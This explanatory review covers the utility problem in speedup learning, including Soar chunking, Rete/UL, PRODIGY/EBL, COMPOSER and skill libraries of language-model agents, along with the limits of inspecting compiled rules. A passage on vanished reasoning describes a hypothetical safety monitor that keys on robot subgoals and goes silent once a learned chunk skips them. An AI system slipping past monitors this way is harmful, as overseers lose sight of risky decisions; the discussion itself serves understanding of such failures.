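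Unique attributes can also make programs harder to write. To describe three blocks on a table, a programmer has to arrange them in a list instead of making them three values of the attribute "block". Soar must then go through the list one block at a time until it has learned chunks that reach each block directly. Converting R1-Soar, which had about 450 rules, took only two days, but it contained just four of these unordered sets, and its chunks hadn't been slow to match before the conversion.

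Tambe and colleagues argued that it would not suit Soar to discard expensive chunks or to stop matching a rule after a time limit. A time limit, for example, might prevent a rule from operating an important external device at a critical moment.

### Keeping the cost below that of the original reasoning

In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom wanted to guarantee, without restricting the language, that matching a learned rule would take no more work than the problem solving it came from. In their experiments, they replaced chunking with a more standard form of EBL, divided the learning procedure into stages and counted the partial matches needed to run the result of each stage. They found that the procedure added work in three ways.

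**The learned rule left out the rankings that had guided the search.** This omission can make a rule incorrect, as in the earlier example of the robot and the locked door. In the Grid task, the rule is still correct, but the matcher has to follow paths that the original search skipped. In a small example with a two-move path, this increased the number of partial matches from 16 to 20.

Soar's working memory stores each fact only once, so when two routes lead to the same intermediate fact, the original reasoning continues from it only once. A learned rule skips the intermediate facts, so the matcher has to repeat the later steps for each route. In the small example, this raised the number of partial matches from 20 to 22.

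**The learned rule puts all the conditions in a single list.** Suppose point A has five neighbours of one kind and four of another, and each leads to one further point. In the original reasoning, one rule follows the first branch in 5 + 5 = 10 partial matches, another follows the second in 4 + 4 = 8, and a third combines the results in 5 + 20 = 25, for a total of 43. With a single list, the matcher completes the first branch and then repeats the second for each of the five results, which takes 5 + 5 + 20 + 20 = 50 partial matches.

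Kim and Rosenbloom modified the procedure so that the learned rule includes the rankings, the matcher combines equivalent partial matches, and the conditions keep the branches of the original reasoning. They proved that such a rule never needs more partial matches than the original problem solving in the situation where Soar learned it. On a longer grid problem, the ordinary rule produced up to 3,989 partial matches at a single condition, while the modified rule never produced more than four.

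Partial matches are only an approximate measure of time, so the researchers also timed the program on three tasks that were known to produce expensive rules:

| Task | Ordinary learned rules | Modified learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, six moves | 8 times slower | More than twice as fast |
| Grid, seven moves | About 80 times slower | More than twice as fast |
| 3-Queens | More than 10 times slower | 3 to 4 times faster |
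| 4-Queens | Could not finish learning | 3 to 4 times faster |
| Magic Square | Could not finish learning | Twice as fast |

All the comparisons are with Soar before learning. In 4-Queens, the ordinary rule produced more than eight million partial matches before the program ran out of memory.

The guarantee does not cover new situations, where a learned rule might fire even though Soar would otherwise have used a method that takes less computation. Kim and Rosenbloom compare this to Einstellung, people's tendency to stick with a familiar method when a better one is available. The modified rules are also more specific, because they include the rankings, and the researchers had not yet established how many more of them Soar would need. Their nested conditions also make them harder for people to read.

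### A hundred thousand cheap rules

A large number of rules can slow a program down even if each one is quick to match. In the Grid task with unique attributes, 142 chunks that were each quick to match together made each step take about twice as long. Doorenbos (1995) studied this effect on a much larger scale in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, using seven Soar programs that each learned more than 100,000 rules.

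Soar's standard matcher, Rete, avoids a lot of repeated work by keeping partial matches from one cycle to the next. When several rules begin with the same conditions, it can also match those conditions once for all of them. Even so, in all seven programs, the time needed to process a change to working memory grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

The contents of the programs' working memory also changed as they learned, which might have caused the slowdown instead. To check, Doorenbos recorded 100,000 changes to working memory near the end of each program's run and replayed them with different numbers of rules. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 rules still made processing the changes take about ten times as long.

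This was surprising because earlier studies had found that a change to working memory affected only 20 to 30 rules, in programs of about 100 to 1,000 rules. A change affects a rule if the added or deleted fact matches one of the rule's conditions, even if its other conditions aren't met. In Doorenbos's programs, the average change affected around 10,000.

The earlier programs were written by hand. Programmers tend to divide a task into small parts and write a few rules for each, so most facts matter to only a few rules. Learned rules often repeat the same general conditions. For example, a program called SCA-Fixed learned to classify objects with rules of this kind:

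*If the task is to predict an object's class, and the object has six features, and feature 5 has the value 10, and feature 3 has the value 6, and so on, then predict class 7.*

The program learned 154,251 rules. All of them test whether the task is to predict a class, and about one in twelve also tests whether the object has six features. Each new rule therefore increases the number of rules that these facts affect.

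Most of the resulting work is wasted. If feature 5 of the current object is not 10, the rule above has no partial match that could reach its condition on feature 3. But when Rete receives the fact that feature 3 is 6, it still looks for a partial match to extend at that condition. With 100,000 rules, it may do this thousands of times for a single fact.

Doorenbos's matcher, Rete/UL, avoids these useless checks by temporarily disconnecting parts of the network. While a condition has no partial matches to extend, Rete/UL stops sending it new facts. When there are partial matches but no facts that fit the condition, it stops sending new partial matches. If both are missing, it can't stop sending both, because the condition would receive neither and could miss a later match. The two methods can thus interfere, and *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* describes a way to combine them and proves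 that it minimizes the interference.

With 100,000 rules, Rete/UL matched them roughly 100 times faster than Rete. Doorenbos also measured how learning affected the total time each program took to solve a set of test problems:

| Program | Task | Effect of learning with Rete | Effect of learning with Rete/UL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Assembling circuit boards | 2.0 times slower | 4.3 times faster |
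| Dispatcher | Sending messages within an organization | 1.4 times slower | 3.4 times faster |
| Merle | Scheduling a windshield factory | 10.6 times slower | 1.5 times faster |
| Sched | Scheduling jobs on two machines | 16 times slower | 1.3 times faster |
| Radar | Classifying aircraft | 40 times slower | 4.7 times slower |
| SCA-Fixed | Classifying objects | 49 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
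| SCA-Random | Classifying objects | 40 times slower | 2.1 times slower |

The four programs that became faster with Rete/UL all learned in order to save time. The other three learned in order to classify more accurately, so a small slowdown was acceptable. Assembler's test boards came from the set it had practised on, so its result applies only to familiar boards.

Whether a learned rule is worth having therefore depends partly on the matcher. The same kind of learning slowed Merle down by a factor of ten with one matcher and sped it up with another. Doorenbos points out that most papers on programs that learned rules slowed down didn't name the matcher, which makes it hard to know how much of a reported slowdown came from the rules.

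SCA-Fixed went on to learn more than a million rules with no significant increase in matching time. SCA-Random was the only program whose matching time still rose in proportion to the number of rules, though much less steeply than with Rete. The two programs were almost the same, except that SCA-Fixed always processed an object's features in the same order, while SCA-Random used a different order for each training example.

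These results are experimental, and Rete/UL can't guarantee fast matching for every set of rules. Doorenbos conjectured that no efficient matcher could, even if working memory were only a set of symbols and each rule only tested whether certain symbols were present. He was concerned with the number of rules, so his work doesn't solve the problem of single rules that take a long time to match. Kim and Rosenbloom expected to be able to combine his improvements with their own, but their rules were structured differently from the ones he had tested, and they left the combination to future work.

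## Choosing which shortcuts to keep

Restricted descriptions and better matchers both reduce the computation needed to test rules. A program can also keep fewer rules, but then it needs a way to decide which ones are worth keeping. Steven Minton, whose earlier program MORRIS stored only some of its macros, built such a selection method into PRODIGY/EBL, the explanation-based learning component of the general-purpose planner PRODIGY.

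### The utility formula

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put the principle in general terms: the total benefit of applying a piece of knowledge has to exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. In 1988 Minton made this a formula, which Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give as:

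utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average match cost

The average saving is the search time the rule avoids when it applies. The frequency of use is the probability that the rule applies when the program tests it. The average match cost is the average time a test takes.

Suppose a rule takes 10 milliseconds to check, applies in 2% of checks and saves 400 milliseconds when it applies. Its utility is 0.02 × 400 − 10 = −2, so the program loses an average of 2 milliseconds per check.

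This rule would break even if it applied in 2.5% of checks, or saved 500 milliseconds each time it applied, or took 8 milliseconds to test. A faster matcher or a different set of problems could therefore make it worth keeping. On problems where it applied in 5% of checks, it would save a net 10 milliseconds per check on average.

### What PRODIGY/EBL learned from

PRODIGY plans backwards from its goal. It picks a goal condition that isn't true yet, finds an operator that would make it true, and then works on that operator's preconditions. At each step, it chooses which unfinished plan to continue, which goal to pursue, which operator to use or which objects to use it on. PRODIGY/EBL learned control rules for these choices. These rules select, reject or prefer existing options, whereas a macro adds a new one.

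*Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) uses a drill press to show why such rules are useful. To drill a hole in a metal part, the press first has to make a small spot with a spot drill, then drill the hole with a twist drill. It can hold only one drill at a time, so a planner that begins by mounting the twist drill has to remove it to make the spot. A good control rule would have the planner make the spot before mounting the twist drill.

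PRODIGY/EBL looked for four kinds of event in the record of a planning attempt, as Zito-Wolf (1991) explains in a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*:

| Event | Kind of rule learned |
|---|---|
| A choice led to a solution | Prefer this choice |
| A choice could not lead to a solution | Reject this choice |
| A choice undid something the plan had already achieved | Prefer another choice |
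| Every choice but one failed | Select the remaining choice |

The drill press is an example of the third kind. In these cases PRODIGY/EBL learned a preference instead of a rule that rejected the choice outright, because some conflicts between goals are unavoidable and such a rule could then block the only solution.

The program's domain theory covered how the planner worked as well as how drills or blocks worked, because explaining why a choice had failed required knowledge of both.

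The resulting rules were usually long. *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1986) had already described a way to compress them so they took less time to test. The program used partial evaluation and simplifications based on facts about the domain. For example, if every block is always on the table or on another block, a rule doesn't need to check this for block A. People supplied these facts, and Zito-Wolf notes that Minton didn't measure how much the program depended on them.

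PRODIGY/EBL then estimated each rule's utility from the example that had produced it. If the rule would have saved more time on that example than it took to match, the program started using it. After that, the program measured the time spent matching the rule directly, but kept the original estimate of the saving and counted it each time the rule applied. It deleted the rule once the total matching time exceeded the total estimated saving. Only about 20% of the rules survived.

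### How much the rules helped

Minton tested the program on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. The planner first learned from selected training problems. It then solved more problems without learning new rules, so that the utility measurements could settle. Finally, it attempted test problems of increasing difficulty.

In all three domains, PRODIGY was two to three times as fast with the rules it kept as it was without learning, and nearly as fast as with handwritten rules. Learning control rules also worked better than learning macros in two of the three domains. Minton also compared the contributions of compression and utility evaluation, and Zito-Wolf concludes that both were critical to the program's performance, so storing every rule would not have given the same result.

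Zito-Wolf was less sure what the speedup implied for harder problems. If a rule removes one of three choices at every step of a 12-step search, the number of paths falls from 531,441 to 4,096, a factor of about 130. This factor should grow with the length of the solution. Minton's graphs didn't clearly show this growth, and a constant factor of two or three could be due in large part to implementation details.

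Minton also gave the program easier training problems first, because it tended to learn better rules from them. Long or complicated problems produced rules that were too specific to be useful. A program that learns while in regular use may not get its problems in such a helpful order.

Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts between goals, and few came from successes. This was unexpected, since macro learners and most other explanation-based methods learn from solutions that worked.

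### Etzioni: the structure of the explanation

Etzioni (1990) argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that the program's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations. An explanation is recursive if it proves a statement using another statement of the same kind.

Suppose block C is on B, B is on A, and a planner has to explain why A can be cleared. The planner can remove B from A after clearing B, and it can clear B by removing C. The proof that A can be cleared therefore contains a proof that B can be cleared. A rule learned from the whole proof applies only when exactly two blocks are on top of A, so the planner needs another rule for three blocks and another for four. Each rule takes time to match and applies less often than a single general rule would.

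Suppose a robot hand can't pick up block A because it is already holding another block. This explanation doesn't depend on the height of any tower, so one short rule covers every case. Unlike explanations of success, explanations of failure tend not to be recursive, which would account for why Minton's useful rules came from failures.

If the structure of the explanation is what matters, a program should be able to find good rules by analysing the operators' definitions, without solving any training problems. Etzioni wrote a program called STATIC to do this, and it matched PRODIGY/EBL in all of Minton's domains. *STATIC* (Etzioni, 1991) reports that the program produced its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL and gave PRODIGY up to three times the speedup.

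These results count against the idea that a program must learn from experience to discover which rules it needs. The earlier argument for using examples was that expanding a domain theory in every direction would produce far too many rules. STATIC avoided this in Minton's domains, but those domains were small, and its analysis had no information about which problems would come up most often.

Explanation-based learning has another weakness. It finds the most general conditions under which one proof works, but a different proof of the same conclusion might need fewer conditions. A planner might prove that a route is impossible because three doors along it are locked, when the robot's lack of a battery would have been enough. Etzioni and Minton later found, in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, that PRODIGY's rules often kept irrelevant features of their training examples for this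 reason. Such a rule is correct but rarely applies, so its utility is low.

### COMPOSER: testing a rule before using it

Gratch and DeJong (1992) pointed out in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY/EBL estimated each rule's saving from a single example and ignored how rules affected one another. The control rules PRODIGY/EBL kept could make the planner up to ten times slower than without learning.

Suppose two rules both steer the planner away from the same dead end. Searching the dead end takes 400 milliseconds. Each rule takes 12 milliseconds to test, and both apply in the same 5% of checks. Either rule alone has a utility of 0.05 × 400 − 12 = 8 milliseconds per check. If the planner tests both, it still avoids the dead end only once, so the pair has a utility of 20 − 24 = −4. A program that credits each rule with the full saving will keep both, even though deleting either one would raise the utility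 to 8.

COMPOSER used the same planner and the same method of proposing rules, but it didn't put a new rule into use straight away:

1. The planner solves a training problem with the rules it has already adopted. It tests the candidate rules as well and notes where they would have applied, but doesn't follow them.
2. COMPOSER goes through the record. For each candidate, it adds up the time spent on paths the rule would have avoided and subtracts the time spent testing it. The result is the rule's net saving on that problem.
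3. When the evidence is strong enough, COMPOSER discards the rules that cost more than they save and adopts the best of those that save more than they cost.
4. After adopting a rule, it throws away its statistics on the remaining candidates, because their savings may now be different.

The amount of evidence it needs depends on how much the net saving varies. If X is the average over n problems and V is the standard deviation, COMPOSER can decide once

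n > a² × V² / X²

where a is about 1.645 for 90% confidence. A rule that saves 20 milliseconds per problem on average, with a standard deviation of 100, needs about 68 problems. If the average saving is only 5 milliseconds, the rule needs about 1,080. COMPOSER therefore finds large, steady savings quickly and may never reach a verdict on small ones.

Gratch and DeJong compared several ways of choosing rules in three domains: Minton's robot domain, a domain from Etzioni's work in which PRODIGY/EBL had learned harmful rules, and BIN-WORLD, where the criteria of both PRODIGY/EBL and STATIC had worked poorly. They gave each method 100 training problems and 100 test problems, and repeated the experiment eight times with new problems.

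COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in all three domains. In BIN-WORLD, where no rule seems to have been worth adopting, it adopted none. Keeping every nonrecursive rule gave the worst results in all three domains. Applying PRODIGY/EBL's utility test to the nonrecursive rules helped in Etzioni's domain. In the robot domain, this combination did slightly worse than the utility test alone, and in BIN-WORLD it left the planner slower than with no learning.

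The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, and one nonrecursive rule caused most of the slowdown in BIN-WORLD. This is strong evidence that a nonrecursive explanation doesn't guarantee a useful rule. It is weaker evidence against STATIC, because STATIC generated its own rules, while this experiment selected from rules generated by PRODIGY/EBL.

COMPOSER's guarantee is only approximate. A method called PALO offered a stricter guarantee, but it adopted no rules within 100 problems because it required such large savings at first. With the settings for Etzioni's domain, the first rule's average saving after n problems had to exceed about 3.7/√n of the largest possible saving, which was taken to be the cost of the most expensive problem the researchers had seen. The threshold was therefore about 37% of that cost after 100 problems and almost 4% after 10,000. Given enough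 problems, PALO did better than COMPOSER in Etzioni's domain, but training took far longer.

Both methods assumed that future problems would come from the same distribution as the training problems, so a rule that passed on the training problems could still slow the planner down on a different mix of problems.

COMPOSER also couldn't properly evaluate preference rules. If a rule rejects a path, the record shows how much time the planner spent there, but a preference may send the planner down a path it hasn't tried, which can only be timed by running the planner again. The researchers switched off preference rules for every method in two of the three domains, and PRODIGY/EBL became faster without them.

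### Keeping a rule but using it less

All these methods decide which rules to store. *The Effect of Rule Use on the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (Mooney, 1989) instead studied how a program used them. Mooney's system, EGGS, also slowed down as it learned, so he limited when it could use its learned rules.

A learned rule helps most when it solves the whole problem at once. If a program can also try every learned rule on every subgoal, it may spend a long time building proofs out of large steps that don't fit together, and then repeat much of the same work with its original rules. One way to limit this is to try learned rules only on the main goal. The program then tests each rule once per problem, so a rule that doesn't apply wastes little time.

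In *Searching for Plans Using a Hierarchy of Learned Macros and Selective Reuse*, Dyer (1994) developed a similar idea for macros. He saw three drawbacks to reusing a plan. The program has to find a suitable macro, it has more choices to search through, and a wrong macro leaves more work to undo than a single wrong step. His planner, HINGE, stored macros without estimating how useful they would be. On a new problem, it considered a macro only if the macro would solve part of the problem and create no further work.

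This avoids the risk of deleting a rule that the program might later need. But a strict limit on reuse misses some savings. Dyer acknowledged that other methods sometimes performed better overall, and that his limit had to be relaxed when the problem was incompletely specified. Storing everything also works only if searching the store stays fast. HINGE's retrieval time grew at most linearly with the number of macros.

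### Forgetting, and knowing when to stop

Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott treated forgetting as a part of learning. In experiments in the late 1980s, they found that most of what their program had learned slowed it down, even though it was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting some of it at random could make the program faster. They later described five points at which a program can be selective: which problems it practises on, which parts of the experience it attends to, what it stores, what it deletes and what it uses on a given problem. Minton's test applies mainly to what a program stores and deletes, while Mooney and Dyer worked on what it uses.

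A program can be selective about practice by stopping it early. Holder's *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge* compares the utility problem with overfitting, in which a program learns accidental patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. Holder measured performance on separate test data repeatedly during training, and in both cases it tended to rise to a peak and then fall. His planner learned macros much as STRIPS did.

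| Program | Measure | Final performance as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (ID3), five data sets | Accuracy | 88–98% |
| Neural network with four hidden units, five data sets | Accuracy | 83–93% |
| Macro-learning planner, stacking blocks | Speed | 67% |
| Macro-learning planner, robot and boxes | Speed | 76% |

The last two percentages depend on when Holder stopped the planner. He notes that he could have made them as low as he liked by letting it learn more macros.

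Comparing surplus macros to overfitting is useful because both problems come partly from relying on a limited sample. A rule may have seemed valuable only because its training problems happened to need it. But the two curves need not have the same cause just because they look alike. An overfitted decision tree gives wrong answers, while a surplus macro mostly wastes time, so better hardware or a faster matcher would help the planner but wouldn't improve the tree's answers.

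In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry tried the simplest policy that follows from the curve: keep every rule and stop learning after a few training problems. Each control rule recorded which piece of the domain theory had worked for a given kind of goal. When several rules applied, the program used the one that had succeeded most often. They measured computation by counting attempts to match a goal with a rule or fact.

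In a small language parser with 14 rules, solving the test problems took the least work after four training problems. In a set of 45 rules, most of which described family relationships or were alternatives added to make the search harder, it took the least work after three. After that, the work generally increased as the program learned more.

Whether learning helped also depended on how much choice the original domain theory gave the program. Chaudhry and Holder built three artificial domains with 24 rules each. In one, every rule proved a different kind of conclusion, so the program never had to choose between rules, and learning only added work. Learning was also harmful in the domain where 18 of the rules each had a unique conclusion. It helped in the domain where only six did, though the program eventually slowed down again.

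These experiments are small, and their training and test problems come from the same short lists. The policy also requires testing the program on further problems after each stage of training to find the lowest point on the curve. Holder and Chaudhry accept that this moves the need for a large sample from the training set to the test set. They hoped to predict the stopping point from features of the domain but had no theory for doing so.

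### Skills stored by language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reading the results. Some agents store skills, which are instructions or code from earlier tasks that they can reuse. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote its skills as short programs. It stored the programs it judged to have worked, and later looked for relevant ones by comparing descriptions.

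Dyer's three problems all apply here, though in different proportions. Soar tests a rule's conditions exactly, and this testing can take most of its time. An agent that compares descriptions can search a large library quickly, but a similar description doesn't mean the skill will work. A skill for "exporting a table to a spreadsheet" may look relevant to any task involving tables. The agent may also overlook it when a user asks for "figures I can open in Excel". In classical systems, the corresponding errors come from overgeneral and overspecific rules, but here the description can be at fault even when the skill itself is fine.

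A skill's text also takes up space in the model's context, the material it can read while working on a task. Minton's formula can include this if the unit is tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose a skill's description takes up 50 tokens in every task and its full instructions take up 2,000 when the agent loads them. If the skill fits 2% of tasks and saves 20,000 tokens each time, it saves an average of 400 tokens per task and uses 90 (50 for the description and 40 for the instructions), for a net gain of 310.

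Suppose the agent also loads the skill in 3% of tasks where it doesn't fit, and wastes another 10,000 tokens before giving up on it. These mistakes use an average of 360 tokens per task, which turns the gain into a loss of 50 tokens.

Minton's formula has no term for mistakes of this kind. His rules were proved from a domain theory, so if the theory was right, the main question was whether they saved time. A skill that worked once has no such proof. It may have depended on a software version or file format that its instructions don't mention, and using it elsewhere may produce a wrong answer, which can matter much more than wasted tokens.

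A stored skill can also do harm when it succeeds. Tambe and Rosenbloom describe in *On the Masking Effect* how a program with a learned rule can miss a better solution, like people who stick with a familiar method. For example, an agent might keep using a ten-step workaround for a software bug after the bug has been fixed. Every use would count as a success, so a policy that deletes only skills that fail would keep the workaround.

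Detecting this requires running the same tasks with and without the skill. COMPOSER could judge a rejection rule from one record because the rule only removed steps that were already there. A skill usually suggests new steps, so the agent has to do the task again, as with a preference rule. Language models also vary from one run to the next. COMPOSER's formula gives about 27 pairs of runs at 90% confidence for a skill that raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, and about 500 for one that raises it from 60% to 65%. For many skills, such a test would take more computation than the skill could save.

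An agent can instead record when a skill has failed, for example on password-protected files, so that the next use is less likely to go wrong. But each exception makes the skill longer, and the agent may blame the wrong feature. If an export failed because the disk was full and the agent blamed the password, the exception will only stop it from using the skill on files where it would have worked.

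Skills can duplicate one another, just as control rules can. If two skills cover the same task, removing only one makes little difference, so an agent that tests each skill by removing it from the full library may conclude that both are useless. Deleting both would lose the whole benefit. COMPOSER avoided this mistake with control rules by collecting new statistics after every rule it adopted. The equivalent for an agent would be to repeat its test runs each time the library changes.

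## What can no longer be inspected after compilation

A utility test can show that a rule saves time even if nobody knows what the rule depends on. To judge whether the rule is right, someone has to inspect it, and this can fail in three ways. The program may be unable to read its own rules. The reasoning behind a rule no longer takes place once the rule replaces it. And a person who prints the rule may be unable to tell where its conditions came from.

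### Rules the program cannot read

A Soar rule can test anything in working memory, but not the contents of another rule. Tambe and colleagues describe the rules as compiled code and the memory that holds them as "non-penetrable". When a rule fires, Soar can access what the rule adds to working memory, but not the conditions that made it fire.

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) gives an example of the confusion this can cause. Suppose Soar is winding a watch while trying to recall a list of nonsense syllables from an experiment. Its rules retrieve both "gaf" and "pull the knob, then turn it". Soar can't check which feature of the situation triggered each rule, so it has to guess which item was on the list. General knowledge about watches might settle this case, but such knowledge may not be available in others. Labelling each stored fact as true or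 false wouldn't remove the problem, because Soar would still depend on having applied the labels correctly.

Laird treated unreadable rules as a basic assumption of Soar's design. In the abstract of a January 1988 seminar, published in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #4* (1988), he also listed the assumptions that chunking was Soar's only way of learning and that it only added rules, never modifying, replacing or forgetting any. He and his colleagues had suggested that chunking might be enough for all cognitive learning. Laird called this a radical hypothesis, especially given how much difficulty Soar had in recovering from incorrect knowledge.

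### Overriding a bad rule

If Soar can't find or edit a bad chunk, it has to prevent the chunk from determining its behavior. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposes correcting decisions instead of long-term knowledge. When a decision may be wrong, Soar reconsiders it and learns a new chunk that outweighs the old one.

Laird, Yager and colleagues, in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, demonstrated this with Robo-Soar, which controlled a robot arm under an overhead camera. Its task was to line up small blocks. It first practised on cubes and learned this chunk:

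*If the gripper is empty and in the safe plane above a block, and that block has to be moved to achieve the goal, and approaching is possible, then approaching is the best action.*

The researchers then gave Robo-Soar a triangular prism. The gripper can lift a prism only by closing on its vertical faces, because it slips off the slanted ones. In the camera image, a prism looks like a cube with a line down the middle, and none of Robo-Soar's rules tested for a line. The robot lowered the gripper, closed it, raised it and moved it aside, but the camera showed the block still on the table.

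Soar could now detect that something had gone wrong, but it could not identify the faulty decision. The faulty chunk had supplied a clear preference, so the decision to approach had not caused an impasse. Robo-Soar's simulation of the gripper also did not account for the line, so it kept predicting that the same approach would succeed. Without intervention, Robo-Soar would have kept trying to pick up the prism indefinitely.

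The researchers therefore added general rules that, after an error, forced Soar to reconsider every decision:

1. The rules propose a dummy operator and rank it both better and worse than every other operator. This contradiction guarantees an impasse, even where a chunk recommends a clear winner.
2. In the subgoal, Soar evaluates the available operators again. It rejects any evaluation that its existing rules supply directly, since these may contain the error.
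3. A person directs Soar to the relevant features, here the line on the block and the orientation of the gripper, and then indicates that approaching would fail.
4. Soar learns a chunk from this subgoal. If the gripper is above a block and not aligned with the line, and rotating is possible, then rotating is better than approaching.
5. Soar evaluates rotating in the same way, selects it and turns the gripper. The person signals that the problem is fixed, Soar rejects the dummy operator, and the old chunks complete the task.

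The third step keeps the correction from being too broad. If the person had only said that approaching was bad, the new chunk would have applied to cubes as well. Saying only that rotating was good wouldn't have been enough either, because the old chunk would still have recommended approaching.

On later problems, Robo-Soar aligned the gripper before approaching a prism, but the old chunk still fired. In the decision procedure described in Soar's manual, Soar compares operators with one another before it considers which are marked "best", so the new chunk rules out approaching before the old chunk's recommendation is considered. Once the gripper is aligned, the new chunk no longer matches and the old one takes effect.

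This makes the rules hard to audit one at a time. Someone who read only the old chunk, which doesn't mention the correction, would conclude that Robo-Soar still mishandles prisms. Reading only the new chunk might suggest that the error was gone, but the correction works only when all its conditions hold. If a later change to the program stopped it from proposing rotation, the new chunk would not match and the robot would go back to grasping the slanted sides. The rules that simulate the gripper are also unchanged, and they still predict that a misaligned grasp will lift the prism.

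Laird and colleagues called their way of finding relevant features "somewhat of a brute-force technique", because a person had to lead the program through them. They expected that Soar could also experiment by itself, but that it would often pick irrelevant features and need many more attempts to discard them.

In 2013, Derbinsky and Laird described a version of Soar that removes chunks it has not used for some time, unless reinforcement learning has adjusted them. Soar can do without these chunks because it can work out their results again in a subgoal. This keeps the rule memory small but doesn't identify errors, so Soar keeps a bad chunk if it fires often.

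### Reasoning that no longer takes place

Once Soar has a chunk for a choice in the Eight Puzzle, an observer who follows its subgoals sees only the resulting preference and no longer sees Soar try out moves on imagined boards.

Soar can be set to learn only in the lowest subgoal that produces a result, and longer reasoning can then disappear in stages. As chunks replace the lowest subgoals, the ones above them become the lowest and are replaced in turn. With the usual setting, a result that passes up through several levels can produce a chunk at each level, so a whole stack of subgoals may disappear after a single run.

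Suppose a safety monitor raises an alarm whenever a warehouse robot opens a subgoal to decide whether to cross a wet floor. In the first week, the robot opens ten such subgoals and crosses once, when the floor is nearly dry. From that crossing it learns a chunk that omits how wet the floor was. In the second week, the robot regularly crosses wet floors without raising an alarm, because the chunk applies without a subgoal. Successful learning also reduces the number of subgoals, so their disappearance doesn't by itself show that something is wrong.

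Soar can report each rule as it fires, so a log would show the chunk's name at every crossing. A programmer could also run the blocking test on the chunk, which should bring back the subgoal.

But the second subgoal is new reasoning. It shows how Soar would decide with its current rules and memories. Other chunks learned in the meantime may replace parts of the original reasoning. If the robot has updated its map, it may reach the same decision for a different reason, or reach a different decision.

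In 1989, Soar had no mechanism for keeping an exact record of its experiences. Rosenbloom and colleagues argued that a chunk still preserves something of the episode that produced it, since its action repeats a past result and its conditions describe when that result was relevant. They added that a more general chunk reveals less about the occasion on which Soar learned it. For example, a chunk that applies to any block doesn't identify the particular block involved in that episode. Later versions of Soar have an episodic memory that stores snapshots of the top-level situation, but not the subgoals below it.

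### What Soar's explainer records

People can always print a chunk, but understanding how Soar arrived at it has become harder since the newer learning algorithm, EBBS, replaced simple variable substitution. According to Soar's manual, the complexity of EBBS's analysis makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", and the explainer is a partial remedy.

The manual's main example is a chunk for a robot gripper that picks up blocks. It has 14 conditions. In words, it amounts to this:

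*If the current operator is to pick up block b, and Soar is not merely evaluating operators, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something other than b, and b is clear, then command the gripper to move above b.*

This version is shorter than the printed one because many of the conditions concern Soar's internal bookkeeping. Five conditions describe the gripper and the block, three identify the pick-up operator and its target, and two rule out an evaluation. The other four only locate things in working memory, such as the place where Soar writes commands to the gripper.

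The explainer connects the chunk to five rule firings in the subgoal, which it labels with the numbers 27 to 31:

| Firing | What it did |
|---|---|
| 27 | Linked the subgoal to the top-level description of the world |
| 28 | Recorded that the operator being carried out was "pick up" |
| 29 | Recorded which block to pick up |
| 30 | Proposed moving the gripper above that block |
| 31 | Sent the command to the gripper |

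A user starts with firing 31, which produced the result. The explainer lists that firing's seven conditions and the source of each. Three tested facts from outside the subgoal, so they became conditions of the chunk. The other four tested facts that firings 27 and 30 had created. The user can then open firing 30, which had nine conditions. Five tested facts from outside the subgoal, including the ones that require the gripper to be raised and empty, and the other four lead back to firings 27, 28 and 29.

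This lets someone trace why the gripper has to be empty, which the printed chunk doesn't show. The requirement comes from the rule that proposes moving the gripper, so that is the rule to change if the requirement is a mistake. The chunk's conditions don't include the intermediate step, in which Soar proposed the movement and then selected it.

For each firing, the user can switch between the general rule and the facts it matched. In this case the block was B3 and the gripper was above T1. The explainer numbers the variables so the same number always means the same object. In the manual's sample, the block is called b1 in the conditions and c1 in the action, which may be a misprint. The reader can tell only from the shared number, 161, that the gripper should move to the block Soar wants to pick up.

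A page of statistics also shows that Soar merged two conditions, did not need to repair the chunk and did not rely on the absence of a fact within the subgoal. This rules out two known sources of bad chunks but not the rest. For more complicated chunks, Soar can draw a diagram of the rule firings and how they connect.

Soar's *explain* command can show how a chunk was formed only if recording was on when Soar learned it. Recording is off by default, according to the command's reference page. A user can turn it on for every rule or for a single rule by name, but it is difficult to name a rule that Soar has not yet learned. Soar's developers often record everything while debugging and find the overhead acceptable. A planned view of where the limits on a variable's values came from does not work yet.

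Unless someone turned recording on, Soar keeps the chunk's conditions and actions but not the list of rule firings, the objects they matched or the links between the chunk's conditions and the original rules. A programmer can try to infer these from the rules still in memory. However, different chains of reasoning can lead to the same chunk, and Soar discards a new chunk that duplicates an existing rule. The programmer therefore can't tell from the chunk's conditions which chain came first, or how many times Soar reached the same rule in another way.

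Even a complete record goes back only as far as the rules Soar started with. The explainer can trace the empty-gripper condition to a handwritten rule, but only the person who wrote that rule knows the reason for it.

### When a practised method blocks a better one

The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied a similar effect in people in 1942. He asked them to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution was to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, or B − A − 2C. The same formula solved five problems in a row.

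The next problems also had a much simpler solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the practised formula works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80% of the people who had practised the long formula used it on these problems, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had not.

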